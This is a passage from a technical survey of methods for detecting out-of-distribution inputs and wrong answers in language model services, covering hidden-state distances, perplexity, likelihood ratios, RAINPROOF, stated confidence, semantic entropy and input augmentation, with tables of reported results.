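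Their remedy, GNOME, computes a Mahalanobis distance in both models, rescales each distance using its mean and standard deviation on held-out reference texts, and averages the two. GNOME reduced FPR95 by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with the best earlier method, but it requires running two models. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early. In one of their tests, AUROC fell from 0.955 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 0.919 after ten.

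Both studies used RoBERTa-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Barkley and colleagues tested whether larger models make fine-tuning less necessary. They averaged the hidden states of BERT and of three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, and fitted a single mean and covariance without labels. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant in which the OOD requests fit none of the known intents, AUROC rose with size:

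| Model, not fine-tuned | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.951 |

On CLINC150, even the smallest Qwen3 without fine-tuning beat the best fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0.821. CLINC150 is the near-OOD setting in which the 2023 papers found pretrained models weakest. On SST, where film reviews are the reference set and the OOD texts come from other collections, scale did not help. BERT beat every Qwen3 model even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised its score to 0.981.

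Barkley and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a detector that trains a small diffusion model on the reference vectors to estimate how their probability density changes around any point. It then computes the squared slope of the log-density divided by its curvature. For a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, this ratio is ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical points and 0 at the centre, where almost no data lies. ReSCOPED flags a text whose ratio is unusual among the reference texts, so unlike Mahalanobis distance, it can reject a vector for being too close to the mean.

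The choice between ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance made little difference with the largest model. On SST, ReSCOPED trailed Mahalanobis distance by 0.175 with Qwen3-0.6B but by only 0.002 with Qwen3-4B. On CLINC150, the two were already level at the smallest size. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow, and they found the same pattern with image models. For text, though, the evidence that the gap narrows comes from one model family and mostly from one dataset.

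The study compared Qwen3 only with fine-tuned versions of the much smaller BERT, so it does not rule out a benefit from fine-tuning a large model. For a new detector, an unmodified modern model with regularised Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first attempt. This distance can also supplement a safety classifier's score. A fine-tuned model is also worth testing if the operator expects unknown classes within the same domain.

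### Judging generated answers by their geometry

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) apply similar geometry to a different problem, detecting incorrect answers. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. They treat a language model as a classifier that picks the next token from its vocabulary. At each step, the model compares its final hidden state z with each token's weight vector w to compute that token's logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. Two scores originally designed for image classifiers can then measure how secure that choice was.

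The first, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points in the direction of the winning token's weight vector. The second, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token won. For the winning token a and an alternative b, that distance is approximately

(logit of a − logit of b) / ‖wₐ − w_b‖

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while this distance also depends on how far apart the two tokens' weight vectors are. If token a's logit is 1 higher than token b's and their weight vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 2. If the weight vectors are 4 apart instead, the distance is 0.25, so a much smaller shift in z would change the token. fDBD averages the distance over the most likely alternatives and divides by how far z lies from the centre of the training data. Both methods then average over all the tokens in the answer, and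 a low value suggests an error.

That centre is hard to find because nobody can average the hidden states of a whole pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, which they can calculate from the weights alone. For Llama 3.2 3B, this point is zero. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with this centre and 0.628 with a centre estimated from the CSQA training questions. Perplexity scored about 0.628 too.

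The table compares fDBD with perplexity and the best of the ten existing methods tested. GSM8K and AQuA are sets of math word problems. AUROC here is the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as less secure than a right one.

| Model | Dataset | Perplexity | Best existing method | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
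| Llama 3.2 3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 |

fDBD leads in every row, and it is cheap. It added less than 1 millisecond to the 32 that Llama took per token, whereas some of the other methods generate several answers to each question. Another score based on hidden states, CoE-R, did slightly worse than guessing on CSQA with Llama, at 0.471. But an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78 still puts more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order, which is too many to use the score alone for rejecting answers.

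The method borrows from OOD detection, but it has no reference set, so it does not detect OOD text in the sense used here. It cannot detect whether a request falls outside a service's scope, and it will miss a false answer if the model chooses every token confidently. Liu and colleagues report that its advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. An average over so few tokens is probably much noisier than one over a long chain of reasoning.

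## Scoring text from token probabilities

To generate each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a detector with probability access uses some of these probabilities. Some scores need only the probability of the token that appears, while others need the whole distribution, the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, or a second model. Anyone running an open-weight model can compute all of these scores, but customers of commercial APIs can compute few of them, and usually none with the leading models.

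### Which commercial models still return probabilities

APIs report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so 0 means certainty and −0.69 means a probability of 0.5. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returns one for each token of the answer and for up to five likely alternatives at each position. The limit later rose, and a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano. According to OpenAI's API reference, the log-probability option covers only the model's own messages, so the API returns no log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens.

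OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models no longer return any log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning. An operator can still get log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off (setting the reasoning effort to "none"), though that may make the answers worse.

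Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's API, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Requesting log-probabilities causes no error, so a detector that treats an empty field as zero surprise would accept every text.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but has since withdrawn them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well. Others in that thread reported that code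 that had worked the day before now returned an error. An operator who relies on a provider's log-probabilities needs a fallback in case the provider withdraws them.

### Softmax probability and energy

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest OOD score, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of these values. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that is higher for less familiar text. The energy score uses the logits directly:

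E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Large logits give low energy, so high energy is a sign of unfamiliar text. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a film review logits of 10 and 9, and a recipe logits of 1 and 0. The top probability is 0.73 for both, so the softmax score does not distinguish them. Energy is the negative log of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is −10.31 for the review and −1.31 for the recipe, so the recipe gets the higher OOD score.

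The two texts have the same difference between their logits and therefore the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone don't determine the energy. If someone mistakenly puts a full set of log-probabilities into the energy formula, every text scores exactly 0, because the exponentials of the log-probabilities sum to 1 and the log of 1 is 0.

Energy also works only if familiar texts get larger logits. Standard classifier training doesn't guarantee this, since its loss depends only on the probabilities, which would not change if every logit rose by 5. Both scores take little enough computation to serve as baselines for any trained detector.

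Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, adapt both scores to text generators by computing them at every step and averaging over the answer.

### Perplexity and entropy

For a text of L tokens, log-perplexity is the average surprise per token:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σₜ log p(token t | everything before it)

A token's score is the negative natural log of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.37 scores about 1 nat, and one with probability 0.0025 scores about 6. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average token score, so it ranks texts in the same order as the average.

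An operator can apply this formula to the input, before the model writes anything, or to the answer. The two scores can differ, because a strange request can produce a stock refusal, which is very predictable, and an ordinary request for a poem can produce surprising text. With some models, the operator can score only the answer. For example, PEGASUS, the summariser in the previous section, has an encoder that reads the article without predicting its tokens, so the article has no perplexity under that model.

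Predictive entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, whichever token comes next:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the detector averages H over positions. Suppose the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is also 0.69 nats, but if 1,000 other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 4.15 nats. An API that returns the top 20 alternatives would return only about 51% of the probability in the second case, so the operator could only guess at the entropy.

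Perplexity and entropy can perform very differently on the same model. In the translation tests by Hofmann and colleagues, the perplexity of the output had an AUROC of 0.913 on software manuals, compared with 0.749 for entropy. On the Koran, entropy did better, with 0.860 compared with 0.718. On medical text, perplexity scored 0.731 and entropy 0.505, no better than guessing. An operator needs a sample of the expected OOD text to choose between them.

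### How averaging dilutes a strange passage

Suppose a 200-token request is ordinary except for one pasted phrase in a language the service does not support. The 190 ordinary tokens each have a negative log-probability of 1 nat, and the 10 foreign tokens each have one of 6 nats. The average is (190 × 1 + 10 × 6) / 200 = 1.25 nats. A second request is slightly awkward throughout and averages 1.5 nats per token. The awkward request therefore has the higher perplexity and is ranked as more OOD, though the first request contains the text the operator wanted to catch.

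Scoring short windows helps separate the two requests. With a window of 10 tokens, the highest window average is 6 nats in the first request and 1.5 in the second. But ordinary text also has short runs of improbable tokens at names, numbers and typing errors, and a longer text has more windows that could contain one. The threshold therefore has to come from window scores on reference texts of similar length.

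Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme version of the problem for a common class of decoder-only transformers that copy bit strings by always picking the most likely token. Suppose such a model correctly copies an infinite string cut off at any length, with at least 99% confidence in each bit. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies incorrectly, even though its log-perplexity on the correct answer is at most slightly above 0.01, the maximum that 99% confidence allows.

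Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of zeros and with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew, both a small model trained to copy and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, became less and less likely to produce the final 1, yet the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. A final bit with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to a string's total negative log-probability, but only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 bits. They were studying perplexity as a way to choose between models, but a detector that averages over a long text has the same weakness. They note that LongPPL, a variant that averages over far fewer tokens, would not necessarily have it.

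### Why a foreign domain can look more familiar

Dilution hides a strange passage inside a familiar text. Perplexity can also fail on a text that is foreign from beginning to end. For text from any one source, a model's expected log-perplexity has two parts:

expected log PPL = entropy of the source + the model's extra loss

The first part is entropy, the unpredictability that even a perfect model couldn't remove. Only the second part reflects how well the model fits the source. Suppose maths word problems have an entropy of 1.2 nats per token, because nobody can predict which names and quantities a problem will use, and a model tuned on them adds a loss of 0.1. Code is full of keywords, closing brackets and repeated variable names, so suppose its entropy is 0.5. Even if the model fits code less well and adds 0.4, code scores 0.9 and maths scores 1.3, so code looks more familiar than the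 maths problems used as the reference set.

*GeoOD* (Tabares Montilla, 2026), the documentation for a software package, reports this result with real models. With maths problems as the reference set and code as OOD text, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.352 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.150 on Mistral-7B. The package's own score, which combines Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, had an AUROC of 1.000 on both. The comparison favours hidden states because code and word problems look very different. One developer's package page is also weak evidence for a perfect score. The backward ranking is easier to believe because it has been found elsewhere. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Hofmann and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.417 for the perplexity of the summariser's output. This may be partly because the summariser often produced a fixed copyright notice for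 CNN articles, and a model probably assigns high probability to a sentence it repeats so often.

Reversing the sign would turn 0.150 into 0.850, but the detector would then accept gibberish. A better fix is to flag text whose perplexity is unusually low or high for the reference set. That should work for Mistral, where most code scores below most maths, but less well for LLaMA, where the two overlap more.

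### The ratio of a fine-tuned model to its base

A second model can remove the part of perplexity that has nothing to do with familiarity. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tune a language model on the reference texts and compare its likelihood for a new text with that of the base model it came from:

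S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose a familiar text has a log-likelihood of −150 under the base model and −120 under the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning raised it by 30, so S is −30. A foreign text has a log-likelihood of −95 under the base model and −100 under the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning lowered it by 5, so S is 5. The foreign text has the higher raw likelihood under both models, but the ratio correctly ranks it as more OOD. The source's entropy contributes equally to both terms, so it cancels in the subtraction.

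The theoretical case is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that the best possible test between two known distributions compares their likelihoods. Nobody knows the distribution of OOD text, so the base model is used as a substitute, on the assumption that OOD inputs are at least ordinary human language. Using raw likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD text is random characters, with every string equally likely.

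The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 contain requests to digital assistants. In the last three rows, the reference set is legitimate messages and the OOD text is spam.

| Reference set | OOD text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | Out-of-scope requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
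| SNIPS | Two held-out intents | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row overstates the ratio's advantage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews. Perplexity would be a fairer baseline because it adjusts for length. Length may also help the ratio here. If fine-tuning improved both kinds of text by 0.2 nats per token, a 300-token post would score −60 and a 20-token review −4, even though the two were equally familiar. Dividing S by the number of tokens removes this effect.

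The results on assistant requests are stronger evidence, since the texts in each set come from the same domain. On CLINC150, a method that also uses the labels of the 150 known intents scored 0.982, so labels are worth using when an operator has them. Moving to Llama 2 13B did not improve the ratio's score on that set, which was 0.915. The step from GPT-2 to the Llama models mattered more. An earlier study with GPT-2 had found the ratio worse than a detector trained by contrastive learning, but with the Llama models the ratio beat that detector on all three sets of requests.

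The assumption about OOD text fails for spam. Text-message spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the base model gives the misspellings as low a probability as the fine-tuned model does, so subtracting one likelihood from the other discards that evidence. When Zhang and colleagues had spam to train on, they fine-tuned a second copy of the base model on it and used that copy in place of the base, which raised AUROC on SMS from 0.866 to 1.000.

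### Scoring short questions through their answers

A short question often contains too little text for the ratio to work, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer the question and scored the result. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on maths problems, divided the 30 states that have plants by 50, got 60%, multiplied by 50 again and concluded that the answer was 30. Zhang and colleagues compared the ratios for the question, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question. The table shows AUROCs for MetaMath, with competition maths problems as the reference set, and for law-chat, a legal version of Llama 2, with questions about court rulings as the reference set.

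| Model | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| law-chat | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| law-chat | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| law-chat | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |

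Zhang and colleagues recommend the ratio for the answer on its own, which was the only one to score above 0.5 in every row. But with MetaMath, the ratio for the answer given the question did better on all three sets. With law-chat, that same ratio ranked almost every PIQA question as more familiar than the legal ones. The ratio for the question ranked texts backward in four of six rows. Developers often tune chat models to predict only the answers in their training data, which may be why the likelihood of a question under such a model is so uninformative.

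To compute any of these ratios, the operator needs both the base model and its fine-tuned version, and access to the probability of every token in a given text. This requires open weights, because APIs that report probabilities only for the tokens they generate can't score a supplied text. If the fine-tuning used an adapter, a small set of extra weights, the detector needs only one copy of the base model, which it runs once with the adapter on and once with it off. An operator with only a general-purpose model has to fine-tune it first, which requires reference texts but no labels.

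### RAINPROOF

Darrin and colleagues' RAINPROOF method uses only the target model's output probabilities, but it needs the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step of the answer. One of its two versions also uses reference texts.

The version without reference texts measures how far each distribution p is from a uniform distribution u, in which every token is equally likely, and averages the result over the answer. The main measure is the Rényi divergence:

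D(p‖u) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σᵢ pᵢ^α uᵢ^(1−α)

A small α gives more weight to improbable tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens and α = 0.5, a uniform prediction scores 0, while a prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.88. An alternative measure, the Fisher–Rao distance, is (2/π) arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢuᵢ). Both measures rise as the model becomes more confident, whereas entropy falls. Darrin and colleagues nevertheless also describe the score as the model's uncertainty, so anyone who implements it should check on real data whether OOD texts score high or low.

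The second version replaces the uniform distribution with reference texts:

1. Let the model answer every reference text, and average the distributions over each answer to get one per text.
2. Do the same for the new text.
3. Compute the divergence between the new average and each reference average, and take the smallest as the OOD score.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the new text's average distribution is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the two reference texts' averages are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). At α = 0.5 the divergences are 0.69 and 0.02. The score is the smaller of the two, 0.02, so the text looks familiar. This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, computed on output distributions instead of hidden states. Small values of α worked best, so improbable tokens carry much of the useful information, and an API limited to the top 20 tokens leaves them out. Adding reference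 texts beyond about 1,200 made little difference. Scoring took 0.09 seconds per text, compared with 0.002 for the uniform version.

Darrin and colleagues tested both on three kinds of shift. For language, they gave translation models a close relative of the language they were trained on, such as Catalan for a Spanish model or Afrikaans for a Dutch one. For domain, they gave translation models medical and parliamentary text. For dialogue, they gave meetings, scripted scenes and small talk to a chatbot tuned on task-oriented conversations. The table shows the AUROCs.

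| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rényi, reference texts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

One of the two RAINPROOF versions leads in every column of the table, and on language and domain shifts the uniform version beats Mahalanobis distance although it uses neither hidden states nor reference texts. The uniform version's lead over simpler scores disappears with BLOOMZ, a large model tuned to follow instructions. Darrin and colleagues used German as the OOD language because the model's developers had not specifically trained it on German. The uniform version scored 0.58 and maximum softmax probability 0.59. With reference texts, RAINPROOF scored 0.71, which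 is ahead of Mahalanobis distance at 0.66 but too weak to use alone. BLOOMZ is closer to the models that operators now deploy than the small translation models, so its results should count for more than those in the table.

### When the filter discards good translations

Darrin and colleagues also measured the quality of the translations that remain after filtering. They set each threshold to accept about 80% of in-distribution texts and used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Without a filter, the translation models did nearly as well on text from new domains, averaging 43.3, as on in-distribution text, where they averaged 46.9. In the language tests, they averaged 60.5 on the right language and 18.3 on a related one. The next table gives the average BLEU for translations of the OOD texts that each filter let through.

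| Filter | New domain | New language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 33.4 | 20.0 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 47.5 | 22.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.1 | 20.6 |
| Rényi, uniform | 46.2 | 33.6 |
| Rényi, reference texts | 37.4 | 24.7 |

If the average score of the kept translations falls below the unfiltered average, the filter has discarded translations that were better on average than those it kept. Maximum softmax probability and RAINPROOF with reference texts both did this on new domains. RAINPROOF discarded 63% of the new-domain texts, and the drop in average score from 43.3 to 37.4 implies that the discarded translations averaged roughly 47, as good as those of in-distribution text. This version of RAINPROOF had the best AUROC for detecting OOD text on these shifts, but a translation service that used it as a filter would have withheld good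 translations from users.

Darrin and colleagues make the same criticism of likelihood, because its correlation with quality differs between in-distribution and OOD text. In their filtering results, however, the likelihood filter raised average BLEU across all texts from 48.1 to 55.3, slightly more than RAINPROOF's uniform version, which raised it to 54.8. The uniform version removed more OOD text, 62% compared with about 45%.

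The filter helps much more when the input is in the wrong language. For example, the Spanish model returned a Catalan sentence untranslated. The uniform version removed 83% of such OOD texts, and average BLEU on the remaining texts rose from 50.1 to 61.6.

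## Scoring text when only the answers are visible

Claude and the strongest GPT-6 models return no log-probabilities, so a detector has only the text it sends and the text it gets back. The operator can ask the model how confident it is, compare several answers to the same input, alter the input and check whether the answer changes, or score the input with a second model. The first three methods measure how uncertain or unstable the answer is, which is only indirect evidence that the input is unfamiliar. A second model can score the input directly, but its score may not reflect how unfamiliar the input is to the target model.

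### Asking the model how confident it is

The method that needs the least compute ends each prompt by asking the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100. This adds a few tokens to the answer and requires no extra call. The OOD score is 100 minus the stated confidence.

Stated confidence can be useful for ranking questions even when it is far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the remaining 87 but resolved only 9 (10.3%).

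| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a table like this as the average gap between the stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of conjectures in each row. Here it is 51.3 percentage points, which is very poor. But the AUROC is 0.714, so in about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the model had given the resolved one a higher chance. The AUROC is based on only nine successes and doesn't cover problems that the model would have rated below 50%.

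Some models do much better on multiple-choice questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

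A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models mostly stated 25% on these, which is encouraging for OOD detection because their confidence fell when they lacked the information. However, the response format described 25 as the value for a random guess, a hint that models don't get in an open-ended request.

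Good calibration on one kind of input may not carry over to another. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several flagship models a quiz that involved reading values off images of charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, stated an average confidence of 97.8% but got only 84.3% of the answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% and got 97.1% right. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3%. A threshold chosen for one of these models would therefore be wrong for another. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that a model's self-assessment gets worse under distribution shift even if it was informative before. The quiz result fits this claim, though the quiz was small, with 102 answers per model.

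*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Unfamiliar questions are often hard, so stated confidence is probably most inflated on the inputs that an OOD detector should catch.

Stated confidence barely works with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. No threshold can separate texts that have the same score. A frontier model's stated confidence is easy enough to collect that it is worth recording, but the operator should test it on graded answers from the service's own traffic before relying on it.

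### Sampling several answers

A model without a firm basis for an answer will often give different answers when asked repeatedly. The simplest score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, but comparing the exact words would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

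1. Send the same input several times, with a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. Compute the share p of the answers in each group, and then the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p log p

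If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For each share p, the term −p ln p is 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 respectively, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when they all have the same meaning to 2.30 nats when they all have different meanings.

Entropy captures differences that simple agreement misses. Ten answers split into groups of 6 and 4 have the same agreement as ten split into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, because the largest group has 60% of the answers in both cases. Their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. Another version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities, but this version needs only the text.

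Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which are likely to change from one sample to the next. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose somebody asks a tax assistant about a rule that came into force after the assistant's training data ended. If it describes the old rule in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a question it answers correctly every time. Ten identical refusals also give 0, even if the request was far outside the service's scope.

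*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly self-consistent errors affect detection. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for telling right answers from errors that varied, but 0.461 for telling them from self-consistent errors. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.363 to 0.543. These low values follow almost from the definition, since answers that all have the same meaning have zero entropy, and no right answer can have less.

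The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common. Semantic entropy would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong.

The method also fails on familiar questions with many good answers. Asked to name a desert animal, a model might give ten different correct answers and get the maximum score of 2.30. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out a related problem with answers that differ only in precision. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the reverse isn't true, so the method puts the two answers in separate groups even though they don't conflict.

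*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out something essential, so the right response is to ask what the user means. The study rated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the answers improve when the system discards the most uncertain ones first. Discarding at random gives 0, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

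| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

Semantic entropy here means the version that uses token probabilities. Models looked more uncertain than they should when a question had several valid answers, and less uncertain than they should when it was ambiguous. A model that adopts one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so can give the same answer every time. Stated confidence did slightly better than semantic entropy on questions with a single answer, but its performance fell by more than half when several answers were valid, so sampling is the safer choice for services that get open-ended questions. However, generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one.

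### Altering the input

Plain sampling repeats the same question, so it can't show whether the answer depends on a trivial detail of the wording. If the model has a sound basis for its answer, that answer should usually survive a missing word or a synonym. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, send n altered copies of a question to the model and compute the share that yield the most common answer:

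C = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Yᵢ = Ȳ}

Yᵢ is the answer to copy i, Ȳ is the most common answer, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If five altered copies of a maths problem yield 42, 42, 42, 40 and 38, then C is 0.6. An operator could use 1 − C, or 0.4, as an OOD score. With five copies, C can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many texts will tie. The formula also leaves out the answer to the original question, which takes a sixth call to get.

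Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of altering a question:

- Synonym replacement swaps some words for synonyms.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of pairs of words.
- Random deletion drops each word with a set probability.
- Random insertion adds synonyms of words in the question at random positions.
- Back-translation translates the question into French and back.
- RandAugment applies one to three randomly chosen methods from this list, one after another.
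- Text AutoAugment (TAA) searches for good combinations in advance and applies those.

The tests used three open models, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with five copies per question. The baselines were plain sampling and paraphrases written by a language model. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the three models. StrategyQA is a set of common-sense questions, and the law questions come from MMLU.

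| Method | StrategyQA | Law | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25.80 | 38.19 | 11.50 | 25.16 |
| LLM paraphrase | 36.11 | 46.74 | 58.34 | 47.06 |
| Synonym replacement | 23.31 | 35.42 | 6.22 | 21.65 |
| Random swap | 24.65 | 34.31 | 14.11 | 24.36 |
| Random deletion | 19.18 | 34.65 | 9.86 | 21.23 |
| Random insertion | 25.21 | 36.00 | 12.98 | 24.73 |
| Back-translation | 24.76 | 43.10 | 7.52 | 25.12 |
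| RandAugment | 21.25 | 32.30 | 6.62 | 20.05 |
| TAA | 22.32 | 34.73 | 14.10 | 23.72 |

RandAugment had the lowest average, about a fifth below plain sampling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its random combinations, which produce more diverse copies while mostly keeping the meaning. On two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, random deletion did best, reducing average ECE from 18.33 to 15.12. RandAugment came second with 16.32.

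These gains still leave a lot of overconfidence. On StrategyQA, the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.79 with RandAugment and 0.89 with plain sampling. When a model has firmly learned a mistake, it will often repeat it even if a word is missing from the input, just as it would a correct answer.

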